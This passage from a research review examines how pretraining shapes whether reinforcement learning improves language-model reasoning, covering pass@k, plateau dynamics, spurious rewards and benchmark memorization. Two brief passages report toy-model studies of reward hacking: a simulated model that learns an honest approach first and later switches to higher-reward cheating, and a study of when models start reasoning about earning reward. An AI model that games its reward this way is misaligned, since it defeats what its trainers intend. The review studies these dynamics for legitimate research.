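At 34 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had been trained on more than eight times as much text as Bansal and colleagues' smaller model had been at its first success. The most likely reason for the delay is that OLMo 2's main pretraining stage used mostly web pages. The comparison is rough because the two studies also used different problems, answer lengths and training settings.

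The timing differed by task as well. After reinforcement learning at 462 billion tokens, OLMo 2 scored 97.5 percent on questions about one or two linked, invented facts, but only 8.5 percent on the arithmetic. In Python programming, gains first appeared during mid-training. Even complete pretraining may not be enough for hard enough problems. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to base models without mid-training, most stayed near zero on the AIME contest.

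Mao and colleagues limited arithmetic answers to 96 tokens, which left little room to try an approach, drop it and try another. A skill more basic than backtracking, such as carrying out a few steps reliably and ending on an answer, probably made the later checkpoints ready for reinforcement learning.

### Pass@k as a predictor

Pass@k might be a better guide than accuracy to whether a checkpoint is ready for reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues found a link between pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on both GSM8K and MATH, and they suggest pass@k as a test, one that takes little compute, of whether reinforcement learning will work. Their comparison is limited evidence for this because it relates starting scores to final scores, not to gains. Both scores tend to rise as pretraining continues, so almost any other measure that improves during pretraining would have predicted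 the final scores too.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect pass@k to matter. It argues that later training and repeated sampling can succeed only if the model already gives enough probability to good answers, a property called coverage. Pass@k at large k is a practical estimate of coverage. The paper also shows that next-token prediction improves coverage without explicitly rewarding it.

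Qu (2026) tested the prediction more directly in *Primitives and Paths* by controlling what the models had practiced. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu fine-tuned three small models until they could do each operation almost perfectly, trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples of longer sequences that combined the two, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all copies. The table shows pass@64 on new sequences before and after reinforcement learning.

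| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 48.2% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 32.2% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50.0% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

The two Qwen models could perform each operation, but they never produced a correct combined sequence in the test before reinforcement learning, and they learned nothing from the reinforcement learning itself. A hundred examples were enough for them to start learning.

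Gemma also had a pass@64 of zero, failing all 9,600 attempts at 150 test problems, yet it improved a great deal. Qu then found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. A pass@k of zero on a test set is therefore a bad sign but not proof that reinforcement learning will fail, because the model may still have rare successes on the training problems.

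Song and colleagues' results on logic puzzles showed that a nonzero pass@k does not give a reliable ranking either. However, Qu cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which pass@k at large k predicted final performance much better than accuracy after fine-tuning did.

Sampling more rollouts per problem has had mixed results as a remedy for low coverage. Bansal and colleagues tested it on problems that their model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Training with 64 rollouts per problem needed fewer training examples than training with 5, but it used more computation and reached about the same final accuracy. In runs by Park and colleagues, however, extra rollouts helped Llama on Countdown.

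### Expansion before fine-tuning, sharpening after it

Bansal and colleagues saw both pass@1 and pass@32 rise with direct reinforcement learning. In the standard pipeline, fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less for it to discover during reinforcement learning.

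After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, pass@32 was similar whether a checkpoint had gone through direct reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or both. Direct reinforcement learning counts as expansion because it started from a lower pass@32. Using rewards alone, the model found roughly the range of solutions that fine-tuning taught by example. But the comparison stops at k = 32, and Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only with many more samples.

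Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

### A smooth trend in chess

Shen and colleagues studied the same question in chess, where useful models are small enough to pretrain many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games from Lichess, a chess website. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces made entirely of moves. Each trace follows one possible line of play, returns to an earlier position to follow another, and ends with a solution. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of zero if any move was wrong. They did this with checkpoints of four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

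A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in games it has not seen, was a very good predictor of its later puzzle score. When the models had little reinforcement learning, ranking them by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score, with a correlation of 0.93 in strength. With the most reinforcement learning, this rose to 0.99. The results fit the formula

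R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

Here R is the share of moderately hard puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the computation used for reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference value of C, and f(L) is the value of R at C₀. The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C.

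The slope of the learning curve increased almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Going from 0.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore steepened the curve about as much as going from 5 to 50 billion. Longer pretraining raised models' scores and also made them learn faster from rewards, with no sudden onset of this benefit. Larger models had slightly steeper slopes when pretrained on the same amount of text.

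Starting reinforcement learning too early still gave poor results. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best plan used only 5 percent of a small total budget for reinforcement learning. With a larger budget, that share rose to 32 percent.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning did little to improve the larger models' chances of solving a puzzle in 16 attempts, as in the standard pipeline of Bansal and colleagues. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves that the model already preferred more likely.

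Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model and 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

The design of both experiments makes a smooth result more likely. Fine-tuning taught every chess model to compare lines of play, so all of them had a habit of searching before reinforcement learning began. They differed in their chess knowledge. The mathematics models were also trained on worked solutions first, and their earliest checkpoint came at 10 billion tokens, by which point Bansal and colleagues no longer saw failed runs. If a threshold occurs because a model lacks a habit, neither experiment was likely to find it.

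### Reflection during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tracked one such habit through pretraining. The researchers gave 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2, in three sizes, worked solutions with planted errors, each followed by the word "Wait", and recorded whether the model still reached the right answer. The six sets of questions covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

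The model recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, but this was easy to achieve on the sets that contained thousands of questions. The trend is more informative, as accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76, and explicit remarks about the error became more common on most of the sets.

The researchers then separated noticing an error from being able to fix it. On grade-school problems, accuracy after "Wait" closely followed

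accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b,

where e is how often the model pointed out an error, a is its accuracy when the prompt stated outright that there was a mistake, and b is its accuracy when it had no hint and mentioned no error. Pretraining increased e. Once a model did point out an error, it did about as well as if the prompt had told it about the mistake.

Models had more difficulty correcting their own errors, doing so at least once in 154 of 240 combinations. On GSM8K, the rate at which they pointed out their own errors had a correlation of 0.75 with pretraining compute, but the rate at which they reached the right answer had a correlation of only 0.26. The test was deliberately hard, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had already answered incorrectly.

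The results support the view, familiar from the dispute over R1-Zero's "aha moment", that reflective writing begins before reinforcement learning. The researchers also suggest "a critical threshold of pre-trained self-reflection" beyond which a model is likely to become a good reasoner, but this is a conjecture because they did no reinforcement learning. The arithmetic results of Mao and colleagues suggest that some reflection is not enough for reinforcement learning to help. OLMo-2-7B gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning at 34 billion tokens, though at 38 billion it could already respond to a planted error with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number".

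### Gradual growth or a switch

The smooth and abrupt results are compatible. The chess and reflection studies averaged over many problems, which can hide abrupt thresholds on individual problems. The abrupt results come from narrower tasks, and a limit on training steps may have exaggerated them. Mao and colleagues stopped every run after 500 steps, and Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model needed nearly that many before it began improving rapidly, so some early OLMo 2 checkpoints may have been slow to learn rather than unable to.

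The failed runs of Bansal and colleagues are the best evidence of a switch, because the same checkpoint led to two very different outcomes. But they fit a gradual rise in the odds of success better than a fixed point at which every run starts to work. Most plausibly, the underlying skills grow steadily, and each task has a limited stretch of pretraining in which reinforcement learning goes from mostly failing to mostly working.

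This would be a threshold in pretraining as a whole, not specifically in exposure to reasoning, because a checkpoint at 10 billion tokens has been trained on more of everything than one at 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues kept the length of pretraining fixed, so their 1 percent figure doesn't have this problem.

The model of Bansal and colleagues also had reasoning text in its training data throughout. They acknowledge that their mix contains more mathematics than typical web data. If mathematics stayed at 20 percent of the mix, the model trained on about 800 million tokens of it in its first 4 billion tokens. At 2 percent, it would have needed 40 billion tokens to reach the same amount.

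## Why a rare behavior gives a plateau and then a jump

Skills that grow steadily during pretraining can still produce reinforcement learning runs that either stall or take off. This is largely because a model that rarely shows a behavior is rarely rewarded for it, so the behavior spreads slowly at first and then faster as it becomes more common. Clay and colleagues demonstrated this in August 2026 by training models to say one line from a film.

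### One phrase at different starting rates

The target line is the one about life being like a box of chocolates. With the sparse reward, an answer earned nothing unless it contained the exact line, and extra text around the line reduced the reward by up to half. The researchers used four Qwen models and made two altered copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on film quotes, a fifth of which were the target line, and trained the other to avoid the line. The table shows how often each version produced the line before and after reinforcement learning.

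| Model | Line made more likely | Unaltered | Line suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The unaltered Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100 percent. Its fine-tuned copy started at 29 percent and improved immediately. The unaltered Qwen3-1.7B rose from about 0.5 percent to 10 percent. Clay and colleagues write that it "failed entirely", which is too strong for a twentyfold increase. The run may have ended before a similar jump could occur.

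Those two unaltered models differ in size and generation as well as starting rate, so comparing them proves little. Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Qwen3-1.7B learned the line almost perfectly once fine-tuning had raised its starting rate to 14 percent. The unaltered Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, learned nothing because it never produced the line at the start.

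Clay and colleagues describe a "strict threshold" for sparse rewards, but 3.5 percent is not a general threshold. On their AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started slightly higher, at 3.9 percent, and still stalled at 10 percent, while a copy fine-tuned to start at 27 percent reached 86 percent. The 3.9 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only 5 correct answers out of 128. The model also probably learns less from each success in mathematics, because correct solutions can take different routes and include mistakes, whereas every rollout that contains the film line contains the same words.

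### Rewards for partial progress

With partial credit, the same model learned to solve the AIME problem reliably. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so there are two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. Both include x = y = 0, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

Another language model checked each attempt for five milestones, from choosing a valid algebraic approach to subtracting the pair counted twice. The rewards for these milestones were 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones had larger rewards to make the model being trained less likely to stop at a partial solution. The reward was 0.6 for an answer of 118 and 1 for the correct answer.

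The copy trained to avoid the correct answer, 117, still never gave it, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn. It seems to have learned to do nearly everything except give the correct answer.

For the film line, Clay and colleagues gave partial credit based on how many single-character changes it would take to turn the model's output into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 percent, compared with 10 percent under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0 percent, compared with 0.7 percent. But every version that started at zero stayed there, even with partial credit. These experiments show that a more informative reward can teach a behavior the model almost never produces, but they don't show that it can teach every behavior.

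The type of partial credit also matters. The line has 68 characters, so an output with one wrong letter earns a reward of about 0.985, and the model gains little by correcting that letter. Clay and colleagues think this is why a fine-tuned copy produced the exact line less often with partial credit than with the sparse reward.

### How often a group contains a success

A group of rollouts gives GRPO no learning signal when every rollout fails, so early progress depends on the share of groups that contain a success. With 16 rollouts per group, that share equals pass@16. The last column below assumes 32 problems per training step. DeepSeek used these group and batch sizes for R1-Zero, and they are only an example here.

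| Success rate per rollout | Groups with at least one success | Groups with a success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 43% | about 14 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | about 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | about 0.05, or one every 20 steps |

A single success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. These values don't depend on how rare the behavior was. At low success rates, rarity therefore affects how often the model gets a useful update much more than how large that update is.

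At a success rate of 0.5 percent, it would take about 138 rollouts per problem for half the groups to contain a success.

### An idealized learning curve

A small calculation shows how this turns into a plateau and a jump. It is an illustration, not a model fitted to any of the experiments. Suppose that each rollout either shows a certain behavior or does not, and earns 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A single number z, called the logit, sets the probability p of the behavior:

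p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The average reward is then simply p. Plain policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, changes z in proportion to how much a small increase in z would raise the average reward. That slope is p(1 − p), so

dz/dt = c p(1 − p),

where t is training time in steps and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. A small change in z also changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

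dp/dt = c p²(1 − p)².

The probability p of a rare behavior therefore rises slowly at first, for two reasons. The model seldom samples the behavior, so z grows slowly, and each increase in z adds little to p while p is small. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by alignment researchers, uses the same kind of update for any number of options. Each option's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. With two options, this gives the equation above, apart from a constant factor.

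While p is small, the factor (1 − p)² is close to 1. If the behavior starts with probability p₀, the solution is then approximately

p(t) = p₀ / (1 − c p₀ t).

The denominator approaches zero as t approaches 1/(c p₀), so p stays low for most of that time and then rises sharply. The approximation fails near the end, when p is no longer small. The plateau lasts about 1/(c p₀), so halving the starting probability p₀ doubles its length. p takes about half of the plateau to double, so a run can look unlikely to succeed when it is already halfway to the jump.

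Under the full equation, p takes about 27/c steps to go from 10 to 90 percent, wherever it started. Reaching 10 percent takes about 196/c steps from a start of 0.5 percent, and about 10,000/c from a start of 0.01 percent. So the rarer the behavior is at the start, the more the later rise looks like a sudden jump. By this calculation, a run that has gone from 0.5 to 10 percent, as Qwen3-1.7B did, has completed more than nine tenths of the steps it needs to reach 50 percent.

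The same effect appears in a model of movement control. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026), the force that moves an agent's endpoint towards a target is multiplied by the probability of hitting the target, so an agent that starts too far away hardly learns.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards strengthens the update when successes are rare. For a very large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the equation becomes

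dp/dt = c [p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

The plateau then lasts about 2/(c√p₀), so making the behavior a hundred times rarer makes the plateau ten times longer instead of a hundred.

But this holds only while most groups contain a success, which with 16 rollouts requires a success rate above about 4 percent. At much lower rates, most groups produce no update and nearly all the others have exactly one success, so the average change in z is again proportional to p. GRPO's plateau is then about a quarter as long as it would be without the division, but its length still grows as 1/p₀.

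### A fixed number of steps

The plain policy gradient equation also shows how a limit on training steps can make a gradual difference look like a threshold. The next table applies the equation with c = 1, chosen so that a model starting at 3.5 percent reaches 50 percent after 34 steps, close to the 40-step plateau of Qwen2-7B. The starting probability doubles from each row to the next.

| Starting probability | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
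|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 99% |
| 2% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 4% | 98% | 99.6% |

If these were five checkpoints of one base model, the behavior would have grown at a steady rate throughout pretraining, but 100 steps of reinforcement learning on each would produce almost no gain for the first two and near-perfect results for the last two. The threshold would appear to lie between 1 and 2 percent.

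The threshold is roughly the starting probability at which the plateau lasts as long as the run, or p₀ = 1/(cT) for a run of T steps. It therefore depends on the length of the run and is not a fixed property of the base model. With 300 steps, it lies between 0.25 and 0.5 percent.

### When a behavior only helps

Saying the film line in the experiment guarantees a correct answer, but checking and backtracking only make one more likely. If they raise the probability of a correct answer by Δ, the right side of the equation for dz/dt is multiplied by Δ, and the plateau lasts about 1/(cΔp₀).

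Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time when it backtracks and 20 percent when it doesn't. The difference, Δ, is then 0.1, and the plateau is ten times longer than if backtracking alone determined the reward. A behavior can therefore spread slowly because it is rare, because it helps only a little, or both. Retrying helps a lot in Countdown, which may be one reason priming had such a large effect there.

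A common behavior that works fairly well can also delay a rare one that works better. Geodesic simulates a choice between an honest approach with an average reward of 0.8 and a form of cheating with a reward of 1. If the cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first and eventually switches to cheating because it has the higher reward. The delay is welcome in this example, but a model that already does fairly well by guessing could be similarly slow to learn careful checking.

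When two behaviors earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes increasingly dominant during training. If they start out equal, chance decides which one the model samples more in the first few steps, and training then amplifies that difference. Small batches and high learning rates increase the role of chance. This could explain why the same early checkpoint succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues.

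Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way, and there are good reasons for caution. In the Harvard experiments with several solution formats, the most common format at the start did not always become dominant. Language models also share parameters across problems, so training on one problem can make a behavior more likely on another. Most developers use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale small updates and may weaken the link between a behavior's rarity and the length of the plateau.

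*Physics of RL* adds learning shared across environments to a toy model of this kind. It examines when a model will start reasoning about how to earn reward, and finds that more varied training can offset a lower starting probability if practice in one environment carries over to others. The single-behavior curve leaves out this transfer, so it probably overstates how long a broadly useful behavior stays rare.

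Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It could help identify why checking or backtracking spreads in a particular run. The summary of the framework does not explain how long a rare trait takes to spread.

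### The coverage principle

The starting probability p₀ comes from pretraining. *The Coverage Principle*, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2025, gives coverage an exact definition by comparing the model with a source of good answers. For a number of attempts N, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a problem, y is an answer drawn from the source, π(y | x) is the probability the source gives that answer and π̂(y | x) is the probability the model gives it. In words, it is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than the source does. A low value is good, despite the name.

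Suppose the source gives a certain solution 10 percent of the time and the model gives it 0.05 percent of the time. The ratio is 200, so the solution counts as missed for N = 100 but not for N = 1,000.

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, where one draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary, and that this is less well understood. Their work therefore supports the idea that a base model's rare answers matter, but it does not prove that reinforcement learning must fail without them.

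The main result is that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss. Cross-entropy adds up the model's errors over every token, so it tends to grow with the length of the answer. Coverage depends only on whether the complete answer keeps enough probability. In models trained on puzzles about graphs, total prediction error grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage stayed about the same.

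In the same experiments, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss was still falling. A model with a lower loss is therefore not always a better starting point for later training. In the chess study by Shen and colleagues, however, pretraining loss predicted scores after reinforcement learning very well, so loss and coverage may often improve together in practice.

In the theory, a model inherits coverage from its training text if good answers already appear there with some minimum frequency and the model can represent the text's distribution exactly. *The Coverage Principle* illustrates what can go wrong with the simplest possible model, one that predicts only whether a rare event will happen. If the event happens once in 10,000 cases and the training data contains 5,000 cases, there is a good chance that the data has no example of it. If it has none, the model that fits the data best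 gives the event a probability of zero.

A language model is less limited than this example suggests, because it can combine familiar pieces into an answer it has never seen. But the example shows why a little exposure can matter much more than none. In the film experiment, reinforcement learning had an effect when the starting rate was 0.5 percent but not when it was zero.

### A proven plateau between easy and hard problems

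A model can also plateau after it has learned the easy problems and before it starts to solve harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* proves that this happens in a simplified setting. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of operations to apply, whose order matters, and the model earns a reward only if it ends in the correct final state.

The proof makes several strong assumptions:

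- The model is a transformer with a single layer. One part of it already performs each individual operation almost perfectly and does not change during training.
- Only the attention part learns. It has to find the right operation for each step, and it begins by attending equally to all of them.
- Training uses REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, and follows the average update exactly, without sampling noise.
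- The problems come in several lengths, in equal shares. Each length is R times the previous one, and R is large.
- The number of possible states, d, is very large, and different sequences of operations almost never lead to the same final state by accident.

The theorem calls a length "mastered" once the model solves it 99 percent of the time, and its reward "visible" once the model solves it 1 percent of the time. After the model masters one length, the wait until the next becomes visible is proportional to

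(L_max / η) × d^(C − 1),

where L_max is the longest length, η is the learning rate and C is a large constant that also equals the shortest length. The rise from visible to mastered then takes at most about (L_max / η) × L steps, where L is the length being learned. (Both results leave out logarithmic factors.) Since d is much larger than L, the wait is far longer than the rise. The theorem covers every length in the mix except the last one or two, which the proof treats separately.

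The reason is that one wrong step usually ruins the final answer. Let Δ now stand for the model's reliability at each step, or more exactly, how much more likely it is to choose the right operation than an unrelated result. The chance of solving a problem of length L is then roughly Δ^L, and the strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

If Δ is 0.8, the model solves about 33 percent of problems with 5 steps but only 0.004 percent of problems with 45 steps. At 0.99, it solves 95 percent of the short problems and 64 percent of the long ones. So the model has to keep improving on short problems long after it has nearly mastered them before the long ones become learnable. But the factor (1 − Δ) shrinks as it does so, and progress slows down. This is the plateau. (In the actual theorem, Δ also depends on the length of the problem, which makes long problems harder still.)

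Problems of intermediate length can keep learning from stalling between the short problems and the long ones. At Δ = 0.8, the model solves about 3.5 percent of 15-step problems, which is enough to provide a useful training signal while it is still learning from the short ones. A second theorem shows that the plateaus are much shorter when R is moderate. Whether learning looks sudden therefore depends partly on the training problems, even for the same base model.

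The paper also considers training on long problems alone. At the start, the model reaches the correct final state by luck about once in d attempts. These successes earn a reward, but the reward carries almost no information about which steps were right, so the update is close to zero. This is worse than in the single-behavior calculation, where every success reinforces the right behavior. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions avoids this problem because it corrects every step separately.

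The theorem concerns the gap between easy and hard problems, and it assumes that the model already knows each operation. It does not vary what the model learned in pretraining or show that the plateau lasts 1/p₀. It also does not cover backtracking or other kinds of search, which the paper leaves to future work.

The researchers tested the idea by training language models on multiplication problems with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned four-, five- and six-digit multiplication when it trained on each separately, so the number of digits at which training stalls depends on the model.

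In mixtures with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, the models learned the lengths in quick succession. With larger gaps, the next length took much longer to improve, and the hardest stayed at zero until the end. That result is consistent with either a plateau longer than the run or a model that would never have learned the hardest length.

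## Rival explanations for why some base models improve

Exposure to checking and backtracking may not explain why Qwen gains more than Llama from reinforcement learning. Some Qwen models improve a great deal on mathematics tests even when rewards are random, which should teach a model nothing if reinforcement learning works by making rewarded behavior more common. Qwen may also have memorized test problems, the checking visible in a model's answers may do little to improve them, and reinforcement learning may be able to create backtracking by itself.

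### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics, with GRPO under five rewards. The model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500 before training and improved under each reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
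| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

When the model's most common answer to a training question was wrong, the researchers rewarded it for repeating that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were nearly right, so the reward still favored mostly sound reasoning. This cannot explain why the model also improved with rewards assigned at random.

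Unlike Qwen, OLMo-2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong ones. Qwen's gains shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

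### Mathematics written as code

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers with code were correct 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent.

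The researchers also prompted the use of code directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding a boxed answer no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding wrong answers still helped, so code does not fully explain the gains.

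Before reinforcement learning, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92 percent of its answers, but it was right more often when it did not. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code.

Random rewards can reinforce behavior a model already prefers because GRPO, like PPO, clips large changes in a token's probability. Random rewards and penalties cancel out on average, but once the probability has risen by more than, say, 20 percent, only penalties still count, which pushes it back down. After a fall of more than 20 percent, only rewards count, which pushes it up. A token that starts at 85 percent would have to pass 102 percent before the downward push began, which is impossible, so only the upward push remains and the token becomes even more likely.

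In the main experiment, random rewards stopped raising scores when Shao and colleagues removed clipping. In other runs without clipping, scores rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping takes effect too rarely to explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it open.

Part of the gain may also come from a poor starting prompt. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized results, and argue that low starting scores exaggerated the gains.

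Whatever the mechanism, the random-reward results suggest that pretraining matters. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on many solutions that used code, and reinforcement learning made the model use code more often. But writing code is not one of the four behaviors that Gandhi and colleagues counted. The results also show that a higher score after reinforcement learning does not prove that the model learned from the reward. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* says that increasing the use of code can raise scores without teaching new reasoning skills.

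### Random rewards with other prompts and checkpoints

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with random rewards between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained on 100 mathematics questions, but when it trained on 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, a mathematics competition.

Random rewards only harmed OLMo 3. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, its fine-tuned version fell from 86 to about 32 percent on GSM8K, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed.

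Clay and colleagues think that repeating a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which helps Qwen and hurts OLMo 3. But OLMo 3 already solves 86 percent of GSM8K, so it is not clear why strengthening its tendencies would ruin its arithmetic. The two sets of prompts for Qwen differed in subject as well as breadth, and mathematics questions may simply bring out its mathematical habits better.

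Mao and colleagues also tried random rewards on their OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, using the same kind of newly generated word problems. Random rewards started to help only at even later checkpoints than correct rewards did. They had little effect on pretraining checkpoints, but some runs from mid-training checkpoints reached high accuracy.

This could have happened simply because later checkpoints write more correct answers, so Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. They did this 16 times with answers written by each checkpoint.

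| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Checkpoint from early mid-training | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The mid-trained checkpoint gained more from the same material, so mid-training had changed how the model responded to training as well as how often it was right. Its best run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the averages are a better guide because picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the correct answers.

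In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens. A later mid-training checkpoint's score still rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, the score never exceeded 23 percent. Random rewards can apparently strengthen a general way of answering mathematics problems, provided the model has already learned one and the prompt elicits it. The experiments do not show which part of the mid-training text the model learned it from.

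### Leaked test problems

Qwen may also do well on public tests because its training data included the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a test question and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

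The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word from its first 60 percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of these problems in training.

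Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in its training data. The expressions had five or ten steps and often had long decimal answers, so the researchers gave partial credit for getting close. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 10.2 when the correct one is 10 earns 0.89.

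Accurate rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by making the model recall memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same explanation.

Memorization probably explains part of the gain, but not all of it. Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on new problems, though with a different model. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling the original answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, so its use of code did depend on familiar wording. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems are new, but they also differ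 from MATH-500 by including no word problems and requiring precise decimals.

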